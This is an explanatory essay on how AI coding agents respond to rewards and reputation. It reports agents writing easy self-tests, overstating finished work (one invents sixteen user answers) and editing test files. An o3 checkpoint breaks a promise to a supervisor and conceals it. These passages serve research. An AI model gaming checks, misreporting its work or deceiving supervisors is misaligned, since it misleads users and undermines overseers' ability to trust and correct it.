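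- If any correct program fails the test, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose six programs are correct and ten are wrong. A good test that all six correct programs pass and eight wrong ones fail earns 8. A mistaken test that a correct program fails and three wrong programs pass earns −3. A test that every program passes earns 0, because no wrong program fails it. Training compares each test with the others for the same problem, so it favors the good test over the one that every program passes.

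Wang and colleagues derived this reward from a formula for how useful a set of self-written tests is when someone has to choose between programs:

μ = a × (1 − b) − (1 − a) × c

Here a is the share of tests that are correct, b is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and c is the chance that a wrong program passes an incorrect test. If μ is above zero and there are enough tests, a correct program will almost certainly pass more of them than a wrong one. If every program passes every test, a and b are both 1, so μ is 0. Tests can therefore all be correct and still fail to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones, which is roughly what happened with the ordinary agents in the MONA experiment.

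The researchers trained two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters (weights), for 350 steps. On average across five collections of problems, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 percentage points and the share of correct programs by 5.3. The first figure doesn't show whether the tests became more useful, because ten copies of the sorted-list test would also count as 100% correct. A more useful measure is accuracy when the model writes 16 programs and chooses the one that passes the most of its own tests, which rose by 9.0 points. That gain must come from better programs or from tests that distinguish between them better, and it was larger than the improvement in single programs.

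CURE trains a model to write tests, but the model's work is marked against ground-truth tests that it didn't write. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, points out that CURE still needs these tests, which label the programs and shape both rewards. CURE is easy to misread as an agent that safely marks its own work because its designers stress that it needs no ground-truth code.

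The same arrangement limits the damage from a badly chosen reward for tests. Wang and colleagues gave a test full reward whenever all the correct programs passed it, even if wrong programs passed too. After 100 training steps, wrong programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full CURE reward. Nunez made a similar change to a related method, and average accuracy on programs fell from 35.94% to 33.91%, still above the model's 30.18% before training. Lenient tests did limited harm in these experiments because, unlike in the MONA experiment, they did not decide the reward for programs.

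Training without any ground-truth tests is harder, but Fan and colleagues managed it. Their method runs many programs against many self-written tests, finds a group of programs whose results agree, and treats that group as probably correct. It rewards programs for belonging to the group, and rewards tests for accepting a program from the group and for catching broken programs. One 7-billion-parameter model improved at writing programs by 14.5% relative to its starting performance. But the rule for picking the group became less reliable as the model changed. Using ten problems with known answers to keep adjusting the rule raised the gain to 21.6%.

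Wang and colleagues used tests written by a CURE-trained model as the reward for training a second model, which improved about as much as it did with ground-truth tests. The second model did not help write the tests, so it could not learn to make them easier.

### Tests and self-reports in ordinary use

Coding agents do not generally write trivial tests. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compares tests written by Claude, Cursor and Codex with tests written by people. Tests from two of the agents had a higher mutation score, the share of deliberately introduced faults that tests catch, than the human tests, and tests from the third scored about the same. The agents' tests were also no more likely than the human ones to be vacuous, meaning that they check nothing of substance.

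| Tests written by | Mutation score | Share of vacuous tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 75.2% | 13.8% |
| Cursor | 64.7% | 13.7% |
| Codex | 54.6% | 7.9% |
| People | 56.6% | 13.6% |

Each human test caught 3.43 faults on average, against 0.24 to 1.29 for the agents' tests. The agents earned no reward for passing their own tests during the comparison, so the results show that they can write reasonable tests, but not that they would keep doing so if training rewarded them for easy ones.

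Agents can also stop early and overstate what they have done. *SCATE* (2026) describes how the agent Gemini-CLI was asked to test part of a widely used Java library. It reported that its tests were "generated and verified", although they exercised only 31% of the code's branches (the alternative paths a program can take). *SCATE* also reports that agents tend to test simple methods even when instructed to cover as much code as possible.

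In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu draws on experience training large coding agents to describe behavior closer to the MONA result. The agents would guess which tests the evaluation was likely to run, write a couple of easy ones themselves, and declare the task done once those passed. This tended to be worse in larger and more capable models. Fu's is one practitioner's account and gives no counts, but training large coding agents is much closer to practice than two-step exercises with a small model.

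In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published a study of how often agents overstate their success in ordinary use. It covered 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. Transluce used a language model to compare what the agent told the user in each session with the evidence in the record, such as test results and error messages. It called it overselling if a reasonable user would conclude that the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supported. It classed a case as severe if the overselling was blatant or had serious consequences. Transluce then used a second model to argue against each severe verdict, to filter out false alarms.

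Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the public sessions. In one case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned product, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each, saved them as the user's decisions and presented a summary, and the user later asked where the answers had come from.

The 1.8% probably undercounts misleading reports in those sessions, since it excludes milder cases and Transluce found it hard to catch agents that misled users by leaving things out. There is no matching figure for human programmers, so the 1.8% can't show that agents oversell more than people do. It also doesn't show why they oversell. An agent may do so because training rewarded work that looked finished, because it misread a result, or because it picked up the habit from human writing. Separating these causes would take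 an experiment that changes the reward and keeps the tasks the same, as the MONA experiment did for tests.

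## Check whether the agent has a reputation or a career to lose

Most managers of large companies own little of the company they run, so if they slack off or overspend, the shareholders bear most of the cost. Fama (1980) argued in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* that future pay still gives managers a reason to work. Employers cannot directly see how able or diligent a manager is, so they judge by past results. A bad year lowers the manager's later pay, whether at the same company or another.

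Suppose a manager's results fall 10,000 euros short of what employers expected. Because some of this may be bad luck, employers in Fama's model spread the salary cut over several years. They might take off 5,000 in the first year, 2,500 in the second and 1,250 in the third, until the cuts add up to the full 10,000. A manager who retires after one year pays for only half the shortfall. If results depend heavily on luck, employers cut salaries more slowly. A first cut of 2,000, for example, would recover only 4,880 over three years.

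Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, worked out this idea with a simple equation:

output = ability + effort + luck

Employers see only the output. Extra effort raises it, and employers could mistake the increase for ability. They expect this and allow for it, so hard work does not fool them, but a manager who worked less than they expect would look less able. The incentive disappears if there is only one period, because no later salary depends on the result. It also fades as employers become sure of a manager's ability, unless that ability keeps changing. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, fixed some errors in the mathematics and found that the results still hold qualitatively.)

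Career concerns can also work against the employer. In one of Holmstrom's examples, an investment would reveal whether a manager has talent, so a cautious manager claims there was nothing worth investing in. Similarly, employees want to look good, so they have a career reason to exaggerate in their self-assessments unless the exaggeration is likely to be discovered.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a worker gains g now by inflating a self-assessment. With probability q, someone finds out and the worker loses L in every later period. The worker values each period at δ (delta) times the one before, where δ is at least 0 and less than 1. The later losses are then worth L × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals L × δ ÷ (1 − δ). A worker who cares only about these gains and losses will be honest if

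g < q × L × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Let g be 1, q be 0.1 and L be 2. If δ is 0.9, the right side is 1.8, so the worker does better by being honest. If δ is 0.8, the right side is 0.8, so the worker does better by inflating. The same is true if δ is 0, which makes the right side 0. Honesty becomes the better choice when δ rises above about 0.83. If the work has a known end date and δ is 0.9, honesty is better for a worker with eight periods still to come but not for one with seven.

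The inequality leaves out conscience, so it makes people look worse than they proved to be in the die-roll experiments. But it does show what career concerns need in order to work:

- **A lasting identity.** Other people must be able to connect today's exaggeration with the same worker later.
- **A visible record.** Those who decide the worker's future rewards must be able to see what happened.
- **A future.** There must be later periods, and they must count for something in the worker's choices.
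- **A payoff the worker cares about.** Losing it must make a difference to what the worker does.

If the worker has no identity or record, q is effectively 0. If the worker has no future, δ is 0, and if the loss makes no difference to the worker, L is 0. In any of these cases, the right side is 0, so the worker has no career reason to be honest.

### An agent in training

An agent in training has an identity of sorts, because its weights carry over from one attempt to the next, although training keeps changing them. Its record can also be more complete than any employee's, because developers can log everything it does.

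However, the usual training rule does not use that record. It compares an attempt only with others at the same task, so an agent that wrote ten worthless tests for one task can still earn full credit for ten more on the next. δ is therefore 0 between tasks.

The agent also has no salary to protect, and it cannot save or spend its reward. Some models do act on predictions of what the grader will accept, but passing the current attempt is a different goal from building a reputation for later ones.

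Developers could build something like a career into training, for instance by lowering an agent's reward on later tasks after a held-out test shows that a test the agent wrote was bad. But the agent would have to recognize that its earlier conduct had caused the lower reward, and training would have to attribute the lower reward to that earlier choice. Neither happens if each task starts with an empty memory and training treats each task separately.

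### An agent in use

Users can rate an agent, compare it with its rivals and stop paying for it, but it is less clear what they are rating. A product name can cover several versions of a model and thousands of copies running at once, and a company can replace the model without changing the name. A new session often starts with no memory of the last.

Copying makes an agent's record more informative. Identical copies can do thousands of jobs in a day, and a fault in one is evidence about all the others, whereas an employer who catches one clerk cheating learns much less about the other clerks.

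Because an agent can be copied, one copy may also gain from overstating its work while a different copy loses the next job, or the company loses a customer after the first copy has finished. An employee cannot pass a bad reference on to someone else. The agent does not normally receive the income from its work either, so a fall in sales changes nothing for it unless someone retrains it or tells it about the loss.

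An agent that keeps notes between sessions is more like an employee than one that doesn't, since it can at least find out that an earlier exaggeration caused problems. Whether it then behaves differently needs to be tested.

### Why looking further ahead can make an agent cheat

Thinking further ahead can make an employee more honest, because the gain from exaggerating comes at once and the loss comes later. But an agent that writes its own tests benefits from an easy test only later, when its program passes it.

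In the earlier example, an agent's program passed 60% of thorough tests and all of the easy ones. Ordinary training multiplies the later reward by γ, so writing easy tests earns an extra γ × (1.0 − 0.6), or 0.4γ. The table compares this with the employee's choice, using the same numbers.

| Weight on the future (δ or γ) | Employee: expected later loss from inflating, for a gain of 1 now | Agent: extra credit for writing easy tests |
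|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8, so honesty pays | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.8, so inflating pays | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0, so inflating pays | 0, so easy tests have no advantage |

Longer contracts may make staff more honest, but giving more weight to an agent's later rewards may lead it to write itself easier tests. MONA therefore leaves later rewards out when training each step.

People can be in the agent's position too. A department head who pads a budget in January earns a bonus in December for meeting it, and would have less reason to pad it if they did not care what happened in December. The reversal therefore comes from when the gain and the loss arrive, not from a general difference between people and AI.

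A developer can change that timing. Suppose that one time in ten, a check after the program has run catches easy tests and takes 5 points off the reward. The expected loss is 0.5, and it comes one step after the gain, so it counts as 0.5γ². This loss exceeds the gain of 0.4γ when γ is above 0.8. An agent that looks further ahead then does better with thorough tests, provided the check catches the easy ones.

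### Whether incentives made for people fit agents at all

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that the usual ways of controlling people who act for others may not work on AI agents. Bonuses rely on self-interest, which an agent arguably lacks. Monitoring is expensive when agents work faster than people can follow, and AI monitors may have the same faults as the agents they watch. Fines, prison and disgrace deter only those who care about avoiding them.

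Kolt warns that a developer's attempt to build in the missing self-interest could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with the person it works for, which is the problem that incentives are supposed to solve, and one that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down.

Kolt adds that agents often do harm because they lack competence, and a threat to their reputation would not help with that. This is true of honest mistakes, but incompetence does not explain the easy tests in the MONA experiment, which came from training.

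Kolt's doubts about monitoring also apply less to coding agents than to agents that make business decisions, because developers can monitor a coding agent's commands, as the Qwen Team does, and run held-out tests on its programs. The argument that agents do not mind penalties is harder to answer, and whether agents can have career concerns depends on it.

Economists who model delegation make other assumptions that may not hold for AI. They usually assume that the employer knows every action open to the worker, but an employer who has never considered that a worker might repeat one easy test ten times will not forbid it in the contract. They also usually assume that courts will enforce the contract, and they rarely consider a worker who is more capable than the employer. Changing a single assumption can change their conclusions. An AI agent's lack of a wage is less of an obstacle, because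 the mathematics works with anything that affects the agent's choices, such as computing time.

Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, expect reputation to discipline AI agents as well. They argue that reputation matters wherever people lack information about those they hire, and clients will rarely know exactly what an agent can do or what it did out of sight. In their model, clients use an agent's work history to update their beliefs about its abilities, and they pay more for one with a good history. The agent chooses its jobs and its effort to maximise

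U(0) + δ × U(1) + δ² × U(2) + …

where U(t) is its profit in period t. An agent like this would avoid damaging its name if the future mattered enough. But the model assumes from the start that the agent maximises its long-run profit, which is the very point in dispute. It is good evidence that clients will use reputations, but not that a particular coding agent will try to protect one.

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, similarly assume that a rational agent will put more resources into goals it must answer for, to avoid sanctions. That is reasonable for software programmed to weigh sanctions, but training a language model to pass tests doesn't necessarily produce such an agent.

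### The developer's reputation

The company behind an agent has a name, a public record, a future and income to lose, which is everything that career concerns require. Kolt cites the legal scholars Jacob and Shapira, who argue that makers of AI systems may be very sensitive to reputational damage. If customers discover that a coding agent writes worthless tests, its developer has a good reason to retrain it. The agent may then improve without any concern for its own reputation.

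This works only if customers notice the agent's exaggerations, and they may not. The developer may also miss them if the agent earns high training rewards. Retraining usually comes after the harm, whereas an employee worried about their career may hold back before causing any.

A developer may also be tempted, like Holmstrom's cautious manager, to avoid tests that could reveal a weakness. A reviewer who relies on the developer's reputation therefore needs evidence from someone whose income does not depend on the agent looking good.

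### Giving agents names and records

In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes giving every agent a lasting cryptographic identity and storing its work history on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. Agents could use a good reputation as security for a loan, and misconduct would leave a permanent mark. This would give each agent an identity and a record, but it would not make an agent care about losing its good name, and Xu accepts that an agent cannot be "shamed" into compliance.

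Xu's agents can also issue their own identities. An agent with a bad record could therefore start again under a new name, unless buyers were suspicious of newcomers. People do this too, but an agent can create a new identity very easily.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested whether being recognisable makes agents more honest. It simulated markets in which sellers know what a customer needs and customers do not, as in car repair. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played all four sellers and four customers for 16 rounds. In some markets the sellers kept the same labels throughout, so customers could remember who had treated them badly. In others the labels changed every round.

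Reputation had small and inconsistent effects. Sellers without a stated objective nearly always planned to give customers with big problems a cheap treatment that would not work. They planned this about six percentage points less often when customers could recognise them. Among sellers told to maximise their own payoff, recognition made no significant difference to this kind of cheating. Telling sellers to care about fairness or about everyone's total payoff almost eliminated it, although the fairness instruction led many to sell unnecessarily expensive treatments. Reputation had more reliable benefits in experiments that used the same set-up with people.

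Customers rarely punished a bad reputation, so this is not strong evidence that GPT-5.1 ignores its own. They kept choosing cheap sellers even after losing money, so L was close to 0. Knowing which round was last also weakened the incentive to be honest. A selfish seller has no reason to be honest in round 16, so customers should expect cheating then whatever the seller does in round 15. That removes the reason to be honest in round 15, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

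If the customers who read the ratings are also AI agents, they may not use them well. *CoopEval* (2026) found that language models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Information about a partner's past was also significantly less effective at sustaining cooperation than playing repeatedly with the same partner.

### When a rating changes the agent and when it changes only the buyer

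A rating can protect buyers without changing an agent's conduct. If buyers avoid low-rated agents, those agents get less work and so do less harm. For the rating to change what an agent does, the agent must learn of it, through either its context (the text it works from) or further training. The agent must then connect the rating with its own conduct and choose differently as a result, and the effect must last until its next chance to cheat.

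Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested these two effects separately. AI merchants wrote product descriptions in a simulated market and often invented features, such as being waterproof, to win sales. The platform could not check the products and saw only customers' complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowered a merchant's star rating by

c × (1 + λ × r) × (complaint rate − τ)

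whenever the complaint rate was above τ (tau), and otherwise imposed no penalty. Here r is the current rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The researchers set τ to about 7.5%, to allow for mistaken complaints. They set λ (lambda) to about 3.6, which makes the penalty 4.6 times as severe at the highest rating as at the lowest, because buyers check trusted sellers less carefully. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule. Under a flat penalty they kept 91%.

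The penalty reduced dishonest merchants' sales, but on its own it hardly changed how often they invented features. They invented features much less often when the researchers added a short note after each round in which a merchant's rating fell. The note told the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have hurt them, but did not mention honesty. In the version with memory, the share of merchants' added features that were invented fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for two closed ones.

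The effect also depended on memory. Without it, merchants began inventing features again once their ratings recovered. When the lesson stayed in the context, the invented share settled at about 20% for one of the open models and 16% for the other. Explaining the link between lying, ratings and sales in every prompt left the share at around half.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. Their evidence also supports a simpler explanation, that the merchants followed the suggestion in the note. A note with unrelated advice, given at the same moments, had almost no effect, so the wording mattered. The researchers also report that when the note appeared in every round, merchants became honest even if they lost nothing by lying. A loss may have made the note more persuasive, but the experiment doesn't show that the merchants valued their reputations.

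When an agent writes its own tests, a company could record how often programs that pass those tests fail held-out ones, and stop using the agents with the worst records. This would improve the work the company gets even if no agent changed its behaviour. Using the record in training could change an agent's behaviour, but the record would then be part of the reward and open to reward hacking.

### Questions for a reviewer

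- Does the record belong to one copy, one version of the model, a product name or the developer? Can someone replace the model behind a good name, or abandon a bad one?
- How likely is it that an inflated self-assessment will come to light, and does the evidence come from tests the agent could not influence?
- Do the people or agents who see the record act on it, or do they keep choosing whatever is cheapest?
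- Does anything from this task reach the agent in later ones, through memory or retraining?
- Does the loss come after the gain, and does training count it against the choice that caused it?
- What does the agent do when its rating is at stake? One test is to tell it that its choice will be recorded and shown to future partners, as *SODE* (2026) does in a one-off cooperation game, and compare this with an unrecorded choice. Another is to give it the same warning with and without a real loss.
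- If the safeguard relies on the developer's reputation, who would notice the problem, and how long would the agent stay in use before the developer fixed it?

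## Ask whether reward persuades the agent or changes it

An employee who will earn a 1,000-euro bonus for meeting a target can think about the money in advance. They may work harder for it, set an easier target, or decide that setting an easier target would be wrong and risk losing the bonus. A bonus works by persuading someone, so it can't affect how the employee sets the target if nobody tells them about it.

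In reinforcement learning, the agent usually never receives the reward, because the training program uses it only to change the weights. The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes how a conscious model would experience this: it would wake up with no memories, do some things, pass out, and wake up again slightly altered. The essay compares training to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding those that do and killing the rest, whereas people often compare it to teaching a dog to sit by giving it biscuits. The breeding eventually produces a dog that sits on command, even though no dog was ever given a biscuit.

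The breeding comparison is imperfect because training repeatedly alters one model instead of choosing among many. If a developer also showed the model its scores, the reward would give the model information as well as changing it.

### How hard training pushes

Suppose an agent picks easy tests with probability p and fair tests the rest of the time, and easy tests earn Δr (delta r) more reward on average. Then

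average reward = reward for fair tests + p × Δr

The training program cannot change p directly, because p depends on the weights. In the simplest case there is a single weight θ (theta), which is the log-odds of picking easy tests:

θ = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Log-odds are convenient because they can rise or fall without limit while p stays between 0 and 1. When p is 0.5, θ is 0, and when p is 0.01, θ is about −4.6. If θ rises by a very small amount, p rises by p(1 − p) times that amount. The rate at which the average reward rises with θ, called the gradient, is therefore

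gradient = p × (1 − p) × Δr

The policy gradient moves θ in proportion to this number. If Δr is 0.5, the gradient is about 0.005 when p is 0.01 and 0.125 when p is 0.5, so it is about 25 times larger once the agent picks easy tests half the time. As p rises above 0.5, the gradient shrinks again because there are fewer fair tests left to replace, but it never changes sign.

This makes the habit grow slowly at first and then quickly. If each training step raises θ by the gradient, p takes about 103 steps to rise from 1% to 2%, and about 115 more to rise from 2% to 50%. A developer who looks at the tests after 100 steps will see almost no sign of trouble.

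The formula has no term for what the agent knows, expects or wants. If two agents have the same p and Δr, training pushes them equally hard, even if only one has worked out that easy tests earn more reward. Foresight can affect this push only by changing p, for example if an agent foresees what choosing easy tests would lead to and avoids them.

The size of the gain may matter less than it would to a person. The version of training described earlier divides each attempt's score by the standard deviation of its group. If the choice of tests were the only reason that scores differed, then in a large group the standard deviation would be Δr × √(p(1 − p)), and the gradient would become

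gradient = √(p × (1 − p))

Δr cancels out, so under this rule a tiny advantage for easy tests would change the agent as much as a large one, whereas an employee may ignore a bonus of one euro. In practice, scores also differ for other reasons, so the size of the advantage still has some effect.

### Turner's case that reward does not become the goal

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained in this way need not end up wanting reward. In one example, a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment concern rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. Later the robot may discover that the button changes how it behaves. It could then press the button itself, but that would not put any rubbish away, and training has never strengthened thoughts about pressing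 buttons.

In reply to a common objection, Turner argues that training an agent by selecting for high reward need not produce one that pursues reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet most people do not spend their lives trying to maximise the number of copies of their genes. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

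An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which *Models Don't "Get Reward"* also discusses, shows this happening. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. It had learned to pursue something that used to go along with the reward, rather than the reward itself or the coin.

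Turner also points out that learning can strengthen only what an agent actually does. Someone who realises that cocaine would change what they want can refuse to try it, and the drug then has no chance to change them. This is close to declining a bonus. A language model is in a weaker position, because it picks its outputs partly at random and gives at least a small probability to a great many of them. (How soon it first picks a rare one depends on how many attempts it gets.)

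In a comment on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a model with a good understanding of the world could follow the rule "choose whatever I expect to earn reward". He argued that training should come to favour this rule because it would tend to score better than "try to complete the task", since graders are imperfect and the two rules sometimes conflict. Self-written tests are a clear example, since an agent trying to do the task well has no reason to write the same test ten times.

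Turner now thinks it more likely than in 2022 that a model will pursue reward for its own sake. The original argument assumed that an agent would learn about its task long before it had any idea of reward. But language models have read about rewards, graders and cheating AIs before their reinforcement learning begins, so training may strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. Turner still does not expect ordinary training to produce a model that reliably prefers reward to finishing the task.

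When reward hacking became common, some readers took it as proof that the essay had been wrong. Turner defends the essay by distinguishing two behaviours that people call reward hacking. In the first, the agent pursues the reward signal itself, for example by overwriting the stored score. In the second, it finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing a program that just returns the expected answers. The essay denied that agents would come to value the signal, and almost all observed reward hacking is of the second kind. Anthropic once tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and the model did so in far fewer than 1% of trials.

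This defence seems right but incomplete. The agents in the MONA experiment found an unintended way to score well, and nothing suggests that they cared about the score. But someone choosing a safeguard mainly needs to know whether an agent's conduct depends on what it believes the grader rewards, not whether it values the signal for its own sake. That dependence could exist even in a model that would never tamper with the stored score.

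### People are also shaped by reward

Rewards change people as well as persuading them. A salesperson who earns praise for optimistic forecasts may become more optimistic without deciding to. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, compares a company with a humanitarian mission, an employee who thinks of themselves as a good person, and a future AI agent in training. All three have official principles. The company has its mission statement, the employee has what they say when asked about their ethics, and the agent has its developer's document on how it should behave. Each also changes gradually. Over several years the company adapts to whatever makes money, learning rewires the employee's brain, and training adjusts the agent's weights.

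Kokotajlo thinks people and companies often rule out options that plainly conflict with their principles, then choose whichever of the rest brings the most money, status or power. Whether AI agents will do the same is an open question.

When the rewards conflict with the principles, the principles may disappear, or they may remain in name while behavior changes. The table gives some of Kokotajlo's examples for people. The right-hand column applies the same ideas to self-written tests, which Kokotajlo does not discuss.

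| What changes | An employee | An agent that writes its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| The principle | Quietly stops believing in the cause | No longer treats thorough testing as part of the job |
| What the principle means | Still believes in the cause, but has "added nuance" | Counts ten correct copies of one test as thorough |
| What gets attention | Keeps their head down and avoids thinking about the big picture | Never considers which cases the tests leave out |
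| Beliefs about the world | Accepts a well-paid job with a defence contractor and comes to think the army is ethical | Comes to judge most tasks too simple to need more tests |

It is also possible that nothing changes, because training cannot find a route from the current weights to ones that would score better.

So the contrast between persuading people and changing agents is too sharp, though some difference remains. An employer can give a bonus but cannot decide what it does to the employee's brain. One person may feel proud, another insulted, and a third may hardly notice. A developer's reward, by contrast, directly determines which way the weights move. An employee who dislikes what a job is doing to them can also resign, while an agent in training has no comparable way out.

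Humans are also evidence against the idea that reinforcement must make reward the agent's goal. Kokotajlo notes that few people are obsessed with whatever reinforces their behaviour, and that the closest examples are drug addicts and people who consciously put their own happiness above everything else. Christiano considered this weak evidence about AI, because human brains do a lot besides reinforcement learning.

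In April 2025, Kokotajlo and two other forecasters estimated the probability that pursuing reward or reinforcement would feature prominently in a powerful future agent's goals. Their estimates were 50%, 20% and 5%. They had gone through the same arguments and still disagreed this much, so the arguments alone were not going to settle the question.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

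In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this question directly on checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

Reward-seeking is hard to spot because it often looks like good behaviour. If the grader rewards honest answers, a model that aims for honesty and a model that aims for reward will both give them. To separate the two, researchers need a case where the grader rewards something other than what the people the model works for want. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's own summary of the study, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a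 grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

The researchers picked that example by hand, so it does not show how often this happens. Putting the grader's wishes in the prompt is also an unreliable test, because a capable model may not believe the prompt, or may recognise the test and do what it thinks the testers want to see. In one case, GPT-5.5 noticed the contrast between user and grader, treated it as a test and sided with the user.

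Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. For each claim they wanted it to believe, they used a language model to write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, as if the claim were true. For example, the documents might mention in passing that OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to programs that use single quotation marks. They then trained the checkpoint on these documents in the same way that models are trained on ordinary text. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI model acting on it, since the checkpoint might otherwise have copied the behaviour without trying to satisfy the grader.

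A single belief turned out not to be enough. A model that learns that the grader likes single quotes may decide that users probably like them too, and use them for the users' sake. So the researchers taught each copy two opposing preferences. One copy learned that the grader wanted single quotes and users wanted double quotes, and another copy of the same checkpoint learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking was the difference between the copies:

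gap = share of programs with single quotes when the grader wants them and users do not − share when users want them and the grader does not

The gap would be about 0 for a model that ignores both preferences, 100 percentage points for one that always follows the grader, and −100 for one that always follows users.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that version. The original model already leaned towards the grader.

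They then tested four o3 checkpoints on three matters of coding style. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, and those three with one another. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader as reinforcement learning went on. The comparisons without the grader changed much less. If later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, all the comparisons should have shifted. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

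### When honesty depends on the grader

The experiment with quotation marks tested something harmless, so the researchers repeated it with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

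| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one attempt, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership considered broken commitments serious failures. It then reasoned that its work was usually graded on whether the tests passed. It made the promise, used the tool anyway and did not tell the supervisor.

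The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so they did not turn an honest model into a dishonest one. The big change was the fall to 9%, which happened even though the documents that produced it said that leadership wanted the task finished. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before under both beliefs, perhaps because so many documents about honesty brought the subject to mind.

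A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, produced the same pattern. Beliefs about the grader made little difference early in training and a large difference later.

The team also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by rewarding programs that passed unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. In one version of gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. In a version of Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. These figures concern how the models wrote lists in short Python programs, so they don't measure dishonesty. But the documents never mentioned editing test files, which suggests that the first model had learned to please graders in general as well as to edit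 tests.

An agent that writes its own tests may start writing easy ones without any thought of the grader, then become a reward-seeker as training continues. In that case, a check on an early version is weak evidence about a later one.

### How far the result reaches

The o3 checkpoints came from a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training, so the rates of broken promises are not estimates for a model that OpenAI has released. The study does not show whether safety training would teach a model to put its developer's wishes above the grader's or teach it what graders reward in tests of honesty.

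The rising trend comes from a single run of one family of models, and most of the tasks were short. The promise test also closely resembled the situations in the documents. A coding agent that works for hours may be less likely to recall what it has read about graders, and the researchers found that models often failed to bring up the new beliefs in more complicated tasks. They had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so finding no reward-seeking in a new model could just mean that the model hadn't absorbed the beliefs in the documents.

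Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. This matters less for the comparison between early and late checkpoints, because both went through the same procedure. It would be a more serious problem if the study relied on a single figure.

In tests meant to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in their written reasoning in 30–32% of attempts and acted to please it in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training attempts, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. A reviewer who reads only the written reasoning would miss those cases.

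These results are consistent with Turner's narrower claim. A model can do what it thinks the grader wants without valuing the reward signal, and no model in the promise experiment had a chance to take control of that signal. But the results also show that the policy gradient doesn't always fully explain an agent's behavior. Some models also act on beliefs about what will score well, so changing those beliefs can change what they do.

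### Deterring an agent or modifying it

A teacher who announces spot checks may never need to carry one out, because pupils who believe the threat will behave in advance to avoid being caught. The same announcement does not deter an agent that writes easy tests out of habit and does not connect the warning with its tests. Modifying that agent's behavior requires an actual penalty during training, which would affect the agent even without warning.

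The arithmetic can look the same in both cases. If the gain and the chance of a check are the same, a penalty large enough to deter a calculating employee would also make Δr negative, so training would push the agent away from easy tests.

But the employee can weigh the odds before cheating, whereas a penalty affects training only after the agent has cheated and been caught. If 1% of attempts use easy tests, 1,000 attempts will include about ten that do, and a check that catches one in ten will find about one of them. The other nine earn extra reward, so the single penalty has to be large enough to outweigh them all.

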